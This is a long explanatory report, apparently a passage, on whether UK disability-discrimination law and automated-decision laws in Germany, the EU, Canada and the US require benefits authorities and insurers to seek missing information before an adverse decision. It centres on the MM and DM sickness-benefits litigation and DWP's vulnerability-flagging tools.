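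The committee's comments carry weight but don't bind national courts. Britain has ratified the convention but hasn't made it part of domestic law, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. The Upper Tribunal did treat compliance with the convention as one of the purposes of the Equality Act, and used that to support its view that claimants can rely on future risks as well as past events.

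### Finding out what a system does to disabled people

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Public bodies must consider the likely effects of a policy, but they may still go ahead with it if they have considered those effects properly. In practice, the equality duty can require an authority to seek information about a whole system, whereas the duty of inquiry concerns a single decision.

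The Court of Appeal applied it to software in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force had been using live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passing faces and software compares them with a list of people the police are looking for. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest. The force had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. Its supplier treated the software's training data as a commercial secret.

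The court thought the secrecy understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force, which could not pass its own duty to someone else. The police also argued that an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it. The court accepted that this was a useful safeguard but said it did not satisfy the equality duty, and noted that humans make mistakes too. Nobody had proved that the software was biased. The force broke the law because it had not taken reasonable steps to check. (It also lost on privacy and data protection grounds.)

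*Bridges* was about race and sex, but section 149 covers disability in the same way. Before an authority used software to stop payments when forms are late, it would need some idea of how many of the people affected were likely to be too ill to reply. If the supplier couldn't say, the authority would have to find out by other means. The council in Dent's account, whose supplier would not explain its fraud scores, would find a challenge on this ground hard to answer.

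Other cases against DWP show the duty's limits. In *Bracking* (2013) the Court of Appeal quashed the decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which paid for disabled people's care at home, because the minister had not received a proper account of what closure would mean for them. The government took the decision again with better information, and the fund closed in 2015. The "bedroom tax", which cut housing benefit for tenants with spare rooms, posed an obvious risk to disabled people who needed a room of their own. But according to Legal Action Group's *R (MA) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the Court of Appeal held in 2014 that the minister had complied with the duty because he knew of the risk and had taken it into account.

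### The claim about missing medical evidence

The sickness benefits case is probably the closest a court has come to ordering an authority to seek more information about disabled claimants as a class. Two people, known as MM and DM, challenged how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) assessed claims for Employment and Support Allowance (ESA).

A new claimant sent in a doctor's note (a "fit note") and then filled in a long questionnaire about what they could and couldn't do. Most then had a face-to-face interview with a health professional working for Atos, DWP's contractor, who sent a report to the DWP official deciding the claim. Atos could ask the claimant's doctor for further medical evidence, but its guidance called for this at an early stage in only a few kinds of case.

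MM had multiple sclerosis, anxiety and depression. He mentioned suicidal thoughts in his questionnaire. Under the guidance, Atos should then have contacted his GP, but it did not. DWP refused his claim, and he won on appeal in July 2011. DM had a severe mental illness, probably schizoaffective disorder, and a history of suicide attempts. She had been on sickness benefits since 1992 and was afraid of being reassessed for ESA.

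They argued that DWP should always seek medical evidence early when a claimant had a mental health problem. Failing that, they wanted DWP to follow a recommendation by Malcolm Harrington, the government's independent reviewer of the assessment, that officials consider getting the evidence and explain in writing any decision not to.

In *MM v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (May 2013), the Upper Tribunal found that DWP's practice put claimants with mental health problems at a substantial disadvantage. It relied mainly on evidence from the charities Mind, Rethink Mental Illness and the National Autistic Society. Some claimants lacked insight into their condition or were too ashamed to describe it. Others did not realise that they needed medical evidence, or assumed that DWP would contact the professionals they had named. In interviews, people tended to understate their problems, and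 a short meeting could easily miss a condition that came and went. A well-directed question to someone treating them would often have supplied the missing information.

DWP answered that claimants with mental health problems won about the same proportion of appeals as everyone else, so the process treated both groups alike. The judges rejected this because nobody knew why the appeals had succeeded. Two groups can have the same success rate for different reasons, one of which might be missing medical evidence. DWP also argued that MM, DM and the other claimants who gave evidence had not proved that the practice had disadvantaged them in particular. The judges accepted that, but held that section 20 is about the effect on the class.

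The judges would not require DWP to get evidence in every claim, and they didn't have enough information to specify a narrower change. They therefore ordered DWP to investigate how it could implement something like Harrington's recommendation, and to report back.

DWP appealed. In December 2013 the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of disadvantage but quashed the order to investigate. It held that a tribunal has no power to supervise the gathering of evidence. The claimants had to propose adjustments, and DWP then had to show that the adjustments were not reasonable, using whatever evidence it chose. Disability Rights UK's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v MM & Anor* (2013) reported that, according to a leaked memo, the government intended to do nothing in response to the case.

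### Why both claimants lost

When the case returned to the Upper Tribunal, the judges considered MM and DM individually. They assumed in the claimants' favour that the adjustments the claimants wanted were reasonable and that DWP had failed to make them. Even so, neither claimant could show that the failure had caused them more than trivial harm.

MM completed his questionnaire clearly and in detail, and one judge remarked that it was among the best completed that he and a colleague had seen in many years. The proposed rules would probably have made Atos consider writing to MM's doctor, but the tribunal thought it very unlikely that Atos would have written, because the fit note mentioned only multiple sclerosis and MM had named no mental health professional. He had coped well with the interview, and his distress began with the refusal. He then phoned DWP, appealed, took legal advice and wrote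 long letters to two ministers.

DM's legal claim failed partly because of what she had achieved. Since her last assessment, in 1995, she had completed a psychology degree and a master's, with spells in hospital in between, and she did voluntary advocacy work for people with mental health problems. The questionnaire arrived in October 2014, while she was moving house, and her community psychiatric nurse helped her with it. Atos noticed the mental health flag on her record, DWP obtained further evidence, and she got the higher level of award without an interview, so the existing process had worked in her case.

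The judges acknowledged that this was a "frustrating result for other members of the class" who might well have been able to prove harm. Few of the people who most needed the adjustment could have brought the case, because someone too ill to explain their condition on a form is unlikely to sustain years of litigation against the government. Anyone who did would also be giving the court good evidence that they can cope. The tribunal left open whether an organisation could sue on behalf of its members, which might solve this problem.

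### Five points at which to ask

Although the claims had failed, the tribunal discussed the adjustments that MM and DM proposed, in case the issue came back to court. Each adjustment applied at a particular stage of the process. If its conditions were met, DWP or Atos would have to consider getting further medical evidence and justify in writing any decision not to.

| Trigger | Stage | What would set it off | What the tribunal thought |
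|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Before DWP asks the claimant to fill in the questionnaire | Information showing a suicide attempt, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or that the claimant has an appointee (someone who manages the claim for them) | Not reasonable, even without a pilot |
| A2 | Before the decision to hold an interview | A real risk that the claimant can't engage effectively or that an interview would harm them, or further evidence is likely to help the assessment | Too vague to adopt without a pilot |
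| A3 | Before the interview takes place | The claimant can't engage effectively, or further evidence is likely to help | The same doubts as for A2 |
| A4 | After the interview | A real risk that the claimant couldn't engage effectively, or further evidence is likely to help | A pilot was needed to see whether it would add anything |
| A5 | Before the decision on the claim | The same as for A4 | Too late, and no advance on existing practice |

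A1 had the clearest wording, and a programmer could have written most of it as a simple search. It failed because the data were poor. DWP's database held a yes-or-no mental health flag and a few diagnosis codes, which staff without medical training had entered from the fit note. DM's entry was "Y" and "Mental Disorder", with nothing about her suicide attempts. Official guidance advised doctors to write "depression" on the fit note when a patient was suicidal, because the patient's employer might see it.

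The computer sent the questionnaires automatically, even when a case had a mental health flag. The judges accepted that reprogramming it to hold back flagged cases might not be very difficult. But staff would then have had to either go through thousands of entries that held too little information for a sensible decision or send for the paper files.

DWP's medical witness estimated that retrieving and re-archiving 1.5 million files would cost about £4 million, but also that only about 140,000 claimants were still waiting to move to ESA. The claimants' barrister suggested a total of only £200,000 at £3 a file, although 140,000 files would cost £420,000 at that rate. The judges considered even the barrister's figure a significant sum of public money. Cost is a much weaker objection for an authority whose records are now electronic. But a faster search would not have helped in DM's case, because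 the important facts had never been entered in the record.

By the time A2 and the later triggers applied, DWP would have had the claimant's own account, but the tests depended on judgement. Two health professionals could reasonably disagree about whether someone was able to "engage effectively", or whether more evidence was "likely to assist". The judges contrasted this with the existing guidance, which had faults but pointed staff to recognisable groups, such as people at risk of suicide. They thought examples could improve the wording, but the claimants had not suggested any.

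The judges also doubted that GPs could help much. A GP usually sees a patient briefly about a specific problem and may know little about how they cope day to day. The British Medical Association did not want its members giving opinions on whether their patients could work, and many requests for evidence were already answered late or not at all. A mental health team would know more, but DWP often had only the GP's details.

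The scheme received some 600,000 new claims a year, and the tribunal thought A2 was not robust enough for that volume. Without a clear definition of what evidence would help, staff would have to tailor each request and doctors would have to guess what they wanted. Yet DWP said it had requested further evidence in more than 170,000 new cases in March to May 2013, over 105,000 of them involving mental health problems. Those figures are hard to reconcile with 600,000 claims a year, or about 150,000 a quarter, but they suggest that DWP could already request evidence on a large scale, though choosing the right people and asking a useful question was harder.

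The claimants argued that delay would do little harm, because people already receiving benefit kept it while they waited. The tribunal disagreed, preferring the view of Harrington's successor, Paul Litchfield, that the assessment already took far too long, which left claimants uncertain and cost taxpayers money when someone turned out not to qualify. That is a fair argument against holding every case open, but it counts for less when the alternative is to stop the income of someone who may be too ill to object.

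The claimants' barrister suggested a tick-box menu of reasons to make the written justification after the interview less of a burden. The judges could not see what this would add, since the assessor's report already had a page on exceptional circumstances where the assessor was asked for the supporting evidence. They also thought that a decision on medical evidence just before the final outcome would be made by the wrong people, because DWP's decision-makers have no medical training.

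Under existing practice, an official who was inclined to refuse benefit was supposed to phone the claimant first, explain the likely decision and ask whether the assessment contained any mistakes. An authority that automates refusals will lose this useful step unless someone deliberately keeps it in the process.

The tribunal rejected A1 outright and came close to rejecting A5. The judges had expected DWP to prove that the other changes were unreasonable, and it had not yet done so. If either claimant's case had still been live, the judges would have adjourned to let DWP run a pilot.

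### The "Catch 22" over pilots

By 2015 the case had exposed a problem with using the Equality Act to change a large public system. The tribunal called it the "Catch 22 argument". A pilot can't be a reasonable adjustment, because it doesn't remove anyone's disadvantage, and after the Court of Appeal's ruling a tribunal can't order one. But if a change to the benefit is too risky to make without a pilot, it isn't reasonable to require the change before the pilot. A minister who never runs the pilot would never be in breach, even though a court has found that the system puts disabled people at a disadvantage.

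The judges said the minister "holds all of the public law cards". A claimant could seek judicial review if the minister refused to make any decision about a pilot, but that would be a weak remedy because it might only lead to a decision not to have one.

The tribunal did not have to resolve the argument, because MM and DM had already lost. It said it would otherwise have asked the parties for practical solutions, such as shaping the remedy to avoid serious injustice. It also held that the starting point should be what is reasonable at the date of the hearing. A successful pilot could therefore help a claimant whose problem arose before the pilot began, though DWP would be free to argue that it could not have acted sooner. The judges criticised DWP for not developing its plans faster, but accepted that ending the Atos contract had caused real disruption. They hoped DWP would carry out the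 pilot as soon as possible.

Their reasons for wanting a pilot were good. Nobody knew whether staff would apply the triggers consistently, whether doctors would send anything useful, or whether fewer people would need interviews. Software would make part of this easier to test. An authority can run a new trigger over old cases and see which ones it picks out, without affecting anyone's benefit. That would have settled some of the doubts about consistency, though only a live trial could show what GPs would write back. Authorities now have less excuse for delay, but a court still has no power to make them run the test.

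### The equality regulator's investigation

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Equality Act in Britain, can act without waiting for a claimant who is able to go through a court case. It began looking at DWP's treatment of some claimants in 2021, after concerns that included deaths. It first planned to sign a legally binding agreement with DWP, but on 22 May 2024 it instead opened a formal investigation into whether successive ministers had broken the law (EHRC, *Department for Work and Pensions under investigation for treatment of disabled benefits*, 2024).

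The EHRC's *Investigation and assessment into the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* covers a subject close to that of MM and DM's case. The EHRC suspects that DWP has failed to anticipate and make reasonable adjustments for people with a mental impairment when assessors decide whether a claimant needs an interview or examination, and in what form. The investigation includes ESA, Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability. The EHRC is looking at both DWP's guidance and the assessors who follow it. It is separately checking whether DWP met the public sector equality duty when it wrote and monitored that guidance. The EHRC took evidence from charities, advisers, doctors, lawyers and whistleblowers, but not from individual members of the public.

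Disability News Service's *Equality watchdog completes draft report into ‘unlawful acts’ by DWP* reported in May 2026 that the commission had served its draft report on DWP and was considering the department's comments, which it must do before it can publish. The findings remain confidential, and no final report appears to have been published by early December 2026. The investigation focuses on events since January 2021, so it may not cover some of the best-known deaths, including Errol Graham's.

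A review of PIP led by the disability minister, Stephen Timms, found that the assessment used supporting evidence inconsistently, according to DWP's *First comprehensive review into PIP finds it is “not fit for purpose”* (2026). In November the government accepted the review's proposal for a fast-track route for people with severe, "well-evidenced" conditions, as set out in DWP's *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026). It also agreed to cut unnecessary reviews for people unlikely to improve. Both changes should spare some people a difficult process. But the fast track will help people like Mr A only if somebody collects their documents, and the tribunal found in 2013 that claimants with mental health problems often could not do that themselves.

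DWP has also not shown that it tracks whether staff make the adjustments they have agreed to. In November 2026 an MP asked how a Universal Credit claimant could complain about a missed adjustment, and how the department monitored compliance across its jobcentres. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026), described the complaints procedure and the guidance for staff but gave no monitoring measures. Without such monitoring, DWP would learn of missed adjustments mainly from claimants who complain, which is a poor way to find people too unwell to answer its letters.

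## Do laws on automated decisions require a system to ask first?

Most laws written specifically for automated decisions give people rights after a decision is made, such as an explanation, a chance to object or a review by a human. Mr A probably could not use these rights, so it matters more to him whether a law makes the organisation look for missing facts before it decides against him.

### Germany's rule for benefit decisions

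German law comes closest to a written duty to ask first. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code (SGB X), in force since January 2017, lets an authority leave a benefit decision entirely to software only if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts the person has stated that the automated process would miss. Both rules appear in *Zehntes Buch Sozialgesetzbuch*, the edition of the code from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (federal employment agency).

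Section 31a does not define a reason for an official to step in. A missing form from someone with a severe mental illness seems to be such a reason, but a program will detect it only if its designers have programmed it to. Otherwise it will process every file as routine. The authority would then probably have broken the law, though only Mr A would be likely to complain.

The rule on stated facts in section 31a covers only what the person has already told the authority. If Mr A once wrote that he can't deal with letters, the authority must take this into account even if its software has no field for it. If he never mentioned it, section 31a does not require the authority to find out. That obligation comes from the general duty to investigate in section 20, which applies whether or not the process is automated.

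Under Section 21, the authority can obtain information electronically, hear the person, question experts and send for files. Where the case requires it, tax offices must tell the authority what they know about a claimant's income and assets. Software could make many of these checks without contacting the claimant. Together, Sections 20, 21 and 31a come close to imposing a duty to ask, although none of them requires an authority to phone someone before stopping their payments.

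Outside social security and tax, German federal authorities follow the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG). Section 24(1) has the same rule about stated facts, but the act is stricter about which decisions software may take. Section 35a, reproduced in LexMea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows full automation only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

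SGB X has no such limit, and this could matter to Mr A. German law allows a benefits authority to withdraw payment when a claimant fails to cooperate, but does not require it to. Under section 35a, a program could not make that discretionary decision alone, whereas under section 31a, Mr A's lawyer would have to argue that the need for discretion is itself a reason for an official to handle the case. That seems a good argument, but a limit in the statute would be safer.

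Tax law offers a more practical model. Guckelberger's (2024) lecture on algorithmic decisions by public authorities, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, pairs section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (AO) with section 31a. Both let the authority choose full automation unless there is reason for an official to act. Under the tax provision, one such reason is that the taxpayer has used the space provided for information that doesn't fit the standard fields. An official must then handle the relevant part of the return.

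A programmer can implement this trigger exactly, because the box is either filled in or empty. A similar box on the claim form in the *Kerr* case might have let Thomas Kerr explain that he knew nothing about his siblings' finances, but it wouldn't have helped Mr A, who sent nothing back.

### The hearing before a German authority takes something away

Section 24 of SGB X requires an authority to give people an opportunity to comment on the relevant facts before it issues a decision that interferes with their rights. This covers stopping a payment that a person already receives, but generally not refusing a new claim, so first-time applicants have less protection.

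The authority may skip the hearing in several situations, including when it issues similar decisions in large numbers and when it adjusts an income-related benefit to changed circumstances. A program that recalculates thousands of awards overnight could qualify under either exception. Stopping Mr A's payment because of a missing form fits less clearly, since his reason for not responding is particular to him.

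The VwVfG has a wider exception for any decision that an authority issues with the help of automatic equipment. Guckelberger notes that the act has contained rules on such decisions since 1976. The exception dates from the 1970s, when officials still handled the cases and computers mostly produced the notices, and lawyers dispute whether it extends to decisions that no official has seen. SGB X doesn't contain the exception, so a benefits authority can't skip the hearing just because it uses a computer.

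Normally, a claimant can't have a decision annulled for a procedural fault that obviously made no difference to the result, but section 42 makes an exception if the authority failed to hold a hearing. The authority can still repair the fault by holding the hearing late, even during the court case. By then Mr A could have been without money for months.

A hearing may also just mean another letter. Under Section 15, if a mental illness or disability prevents someone from taking part and they have no representative, a court must appoint one if the authority asks. This is a drastic step compared with a phone call, and the authority can recover the cost from the person represented. But it provides someone who can answer for them, which few laws on automated decisions do.

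### The GDPR's right to a human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers private companies as well as public authorities. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

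Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as is usual for benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify when someone may express their point of view. They can contest a decision only after it is made, but a lender or benefits office may hear their side beforehand. It may also send the refusal first and wait for a reply. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That ruling makes it harder for companies to avoid article 22 by dividing the work between them, but it doesn't require any of them to ask the borrower a question first.

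### What Britain put in its place

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced article 22 with articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the law has moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

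The new articles apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It can do all of this after the decision, and the Act's wording on information refers to decisions "taken in relation to the data subject".

These safeguards don't apply if an official was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the official never contacted the claimant. A separate problem is whether officials who review a computer's output really consider it.

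The Secretary of State could change the position without another Act by making regulations under Article 22D on the safeguards, including "how and when" an organisation must provide them. If both Houses of Parliament approved, the regulations could require a benefits authority to invite representations before its software stops a payment. They could also rule out a particular method, such as a letter to someone who has asked for phone calls.

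The new articles are stricter about health data and other sensitive information. Under article 22B, a decision based even partly on such data can be fully automated if the person has given explicit consent. Without that consent, it can be fully automated only if it is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the processing must also meet a substantial public interest test.

A program that only compares the date on a form with a deadline may use no health data, and would then fall under the lighter rules. Adding a check for serious mental illness may bring it under the stricter rules, so a cautious authority could decide that it is safer to leave the check out.

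But the check can send the case to an official who considers it properly, and the decision is then no longer solely automated. Guidance could make this clear. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft separates the more relaxed position from the "more onerous rules" for sensitive data.

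### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to reduce or withdraw them. It also lists systems for credit scoring, for pricing life and health insurance, and for recruitment. Software that only applies rules written by people is generally outside the Act's definition of AI. The Act might therefore not cover the simple deadline check in Mr A's case, but it probably would cover a model that predicts whether he will reply.

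Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and override it. Under article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This data requirement is probably the closest the Act comes to a rule on missing facts, but it concerns the general quality of the data. An authority could meet it with excellent data on claimants as a whole and still not know why a particular claimant hadn't replied.

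Article 26 also includes two duties to give notice. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Organisations that use Annex III systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people so, according to activeMind.legal. Neither duty gives a person the right to supply a missing fact before the decision.

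Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most Annex III systems, and to any organisation using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6*. The assessment has to identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, and describe the arrangements for human oversight and complaints.

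Like the British equality duty, article 27 makes an organisation gather information about a system as a whole. A careful assessment of a benefits system would consider what happens to people too ill to answer. The authority could then add a phone call to the process, but article 27 doesn't require one.

The right in article 86 applies after a decision is made. Someone who considers that a decision based on an Annex III system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, subject to some exceptions. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. In Mr A's case, the authority could truthfully explain that his form was late, and it would have no reason to mention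 his request for phone calls unless it had looked at that request.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, as explained in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Articles 14, 26 and 27 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

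Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter. The Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment did not change this date. But the right in article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules in article 6 are postponed, so it is doubtful how much a claimant can do with the right before December 2027.

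### Canada's directive and accessibility standard

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before launching a system. The questionnaire places the system at one of four levels. The lower two levels are for short-lived effects that can usually be reversed. The upper two are for serious effects that are hard or impossible to reverse.

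Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper levels. The department must also give notice that it uses automation and check that its data are relevant, accurate and up to date. It must explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the outcome.

A lot therefore depends on whether officials score a stopped benefit as reversible. If they do, nobody would need to look at Mr A's file. Otherwise a human would have to decide, but the directive would not require that person to phone him. Any requirement to contact him would have to come from the ordinary Canadian duty of procedural fairness, which can require an authority to hear from someone before deciding.

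CAN-ASC-6.2, a national standard on accessible and equitable AI, deals with disability more directly. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published it in 2025. Under the standard, organisations should involve disabled people throughout a system's life and look for harm to people who differ from the average, because overall accuracy figures tend to hide them. The standard also supports giving people an alternative to an AI decision. An authority that followed it would probably find people like Mr A while testing the system. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

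### American health insurers

Some of the clearest rules on considering individual facts apply to private insurers in the United States. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that cover people in Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled Americans. Under 42 CFR 422.101(c), a plan deciding whether care is medically necessary must base the decision on factors including the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. This rule has applied to coverage since January 2024.

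In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, explained how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to help it decide, but the decision must reflect the individual patient's circumstances. If software predicts how long someone will need care in a nursing facility, the plan can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must reassess the patient's condition before it gives notice that coverage will end.

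A plan can't properly base a decision on clinical notes it has never obtained, so the regulation implies some duty to get them. Other Medicare rules are more explicit. If a plan needs records from an out-of-network doctor to decide an urgent request, it must ask for them within 24 hours of receiving the request. In some cases it can also extend the time limit if more evidence from such a doctor might change a refusal. Insurers can get more information more easily than benefits offices, because the request usually comes from a doctor who can answer questions about it.

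California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, puts similar requirements on health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review requests for treatment. The tool must use the patient's medical history, the circumstances presented by the doctor and other relevant information in the clinical record, and it can't rely solely on group data. Software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a doctor or another qualified health professional may decide.

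Under existing California law, if a health plan can't decide in time because it is missing information that it reasonably needs and has requested, it must tell the patient and the provider in writing what is missing. A benefits authority could copy this rule almost unchanged, as long as it contacted claimants in the way they had asked for.

Other states have passed related laws. Maryland has required insurers' tools to use individual clinical information since October 2025. Arizona has required a medical director to personally review refusals based on medical necessity since July 2026. A human reviewer makes it more likely that someone will notice missing information, but a rule that requires only a human signature doesn't oblige anyone to obtain it.

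### General AI laws in US states

The broader state laws rarely address the facts of individual cases. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, including disabled people, and has required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. A Texas AI law that took effect on the same date prohibits systems designed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It would be hard to apply that ban to a carelessly designed program that cuts off people who are too ill to reply.

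California's employment regulations on automated systems, in force since October 2025, are more useful. They cover tools that can disadvantage disabled applicants, such as those measuring reaction time, and an employer may have to offer an accommodation, which can mean changing the process before the tool rejects anyone. Separate California privacy rules require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to give notice beforehand and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

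As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act gave people their main rights after a decision. Someone refused a job, a loan or insurance would get the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators have since changed the timetable, so the original text is useful as an example of such laws but is a less reliable guide to what Colorado companies must do now. The right to correct wrong data may also not help when information is missing. Mr A's file might contain no errors and still not explain why he hadn't replied.

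| Law | Before an adverse decision | After it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, benefits (SGB X) | Investigate; use an official if there is reason to; consider stated facts; hold a hearing before interfering with rights, with exceptions | Objection and court; a missing hearing can lead to annulment | In force |
| Germany, general (VwVfG) | Investigate; no full automation of discretionary decisions; wider exceptions to the hearing | Objection and court | In force |
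| Germany, tax (AO) | Official handles information in the free-text space | Objection and court | In force |
| GDPR article 22 | Full automation only under an exception; no fixed time for the person's views | Human intervention and challenge | In force in the EU |
| UK articles 22A to 22D | Limits on using health data; no general duty to ask | Information, representations, human intervention and challenge | In force since February 2026 |
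| EU AI Act | Oversight, data quality, notice and, for some organisations, a rights assessment | Explanation under article 86 | Most high-risk duties start in December 2027; article 86 is formally in force |
| Canada's directive | Impact assessment, notice and data checks; a human decides at the upper levels | Explanation and information about recourse | In force for federal departments |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Consider the individual's history, doctor's advice and clinical notes | Appeal | In force |
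| California SB 1120 | Use individual clinical information; a qualified professional decides on medical necessity | Existing complaint and review routes | In force |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Notice and an impact assessment | Reasons, correction of data and appeal | Timetable changed since it was passed |

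## How can a system tell who needs extra care?

Several of the duties described so far depend on the authority knowing that someone is ill or disabled. The person can tell the authority, a member of staff can record it, or software can infer it from data or letters. Mr A's file already holds his diagnosis and his request for phone calls, so he is easier to help than someone with the same illness and an empty record.

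### What people say about themselves

Asking people is the easiest method. *Universal credit, mental health and reasonable adjustments*, by Williams and Lynch, quotes internal DWP guidance that at every contact, whether by phone, online or in writing, staff "must actively seek to find out" if a customer needs extra support or a reasonable adjustment.

CPAG's *Making adjustments?* draws on interviews with 27 Universal Credit claimants with mental health problems, held over six months in 2021. None reported being expressly asked whether they needed an adjustment, though more than two-thirds had mentioned their condition when they applied. Only two said that their work coach, the official who helps claimants look for work, had asked how their mental health affected daily life. A sample of 27 can't show how often staff ask nationally, and DWP has no ready figures on adjustments. When CPAG requested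 them, the department replied that it recorded adjustments as text, so counting them would mean reading every claimant's file.

Some interviewees also kept quiet about their health because they feared DWP would refuse their claim, and as a result some ended up in the wrong group for work requirements. The wording of the question can be another barrier, because "reasonable adjustment" is a legal term. "How would you like us to contact you?" is easier to answer and doesn't require a diagnosis. People give up little privacy by answering it because they decide what to reveal. Mr A could have asked for phone calls without mentioning his illness.

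Some organisations score people's answers to a questionnaire. Homelessness services, for example, used one called the VI-SPDAT to rank clients by vulnerability. Specialists objected that it oversimplified people's circumstances, and services began to phase it out in December 2020, according to *Understanding Data Usage when Making High-Stakes Frontline Decisions in Homelessness Services* (Masrani, Messier and colleagues, 2025). In the study's fieldwork at a large emergency shelter in Calgary, staff seemed reluctant to hand decisions about vulnerable people to data systems.

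### What staff record

A staff flag can be a tick in a field or a note on the file. Someone has to notice the problem and record it, and the next person or program has to read the record. CPAG's interviewees often had to repeat their circumstances to new staff, who seemed not to have looked at the file or not to have found the information in it. A flag can also go out of date, since people move in and out of what DWP calls complex needs. Flags intrude more on privacy than asking claimants directly, because claimants may not know what an official has written about them or who can see it.

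These weaknesses matter most just before a payment stops. DWP uses software to pick out Universal Credit claims that may involve fraud or error, and its Enhanced Review Team then looks at them. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, wrote to DWP threatening court action on behalf of an organisation that supports claimants. The charity believed that some payments stopped automatically when the software flagged a claim, or before staff had reviewed it properly. DWP has said publicly that a person is involved before it makes such decisions.

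DWP released guidance for the team, effective from 10 April 2023, in response to a freedom of information request. The guidance appears to require "vulnerability checks" on a flagged claim before anyone suspends it. The Public Law Project doubted that the checks worked and said its clients routinely lost payments without a review. These are one side's allegations, and the charity acknowledged that it had limited information because DWP had disclosed so little.

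The check comes at the right moment, and searching a file takes very little work. But, like the early trigger that the Upper Tribunal rejected in the sickness benefits case, it can't find needs that nobody has recorded, and a reviewer might take an empty field to mean that it is safe to stop the payment. The record should therefore distinguish between "no extra needs" and "nobody has asked".

### What software infers

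DWP also uses software to look for people at risk. Its most senior official told MPs about these plans in January 2025, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025).

DWP's official record *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a program that scans about 2 million messages a month in the Universal Credit online journal. The program finds particular words and phrases in each message and weights them to estimate the probability that the message is urgent. If the estimate passes a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen. Previously, specialist staff added flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours.

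In 2024 the tool flagged 79.7 per cent of urgent messages (its recall), and 15.3 per cent of the messages it flagged were urgent (its precision). If one message in 100 is urgent, roughly the proportion in the data DWP used to build the tool, it would flag about 104,000 messages each month, of which 16,000 would be urgent, and miss another 4,000 urgent ones. The false alarms do little harm, because staff just read those messages sooner. Staff still answer the messages that the tool doesn't flag, though perhaps too late for someone in danger.

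The real number of misses may be higher. The tool learned from flags added by specialist staff, who had looked only at messages containing certain key words, so urgent messages without those words went into the data as ordinary ones. Unusual spelling can also cause errors, which is worrying because some of the writers are ill or distressed.

A second tool processes the post. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, it handles about 25,000 letters and other documents a day, excluding DWP's own forms. It converts handwriting to text and removes personal data. A language model called BART then estimates whether the text implies a statement about each of a set of themes, such as suicide and self-harm or domestic abuse. Staff get a daily list of reference numbers. They can call up the original letters and decide whether to act. DWP says the tool does not influence entitlement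 decisions.

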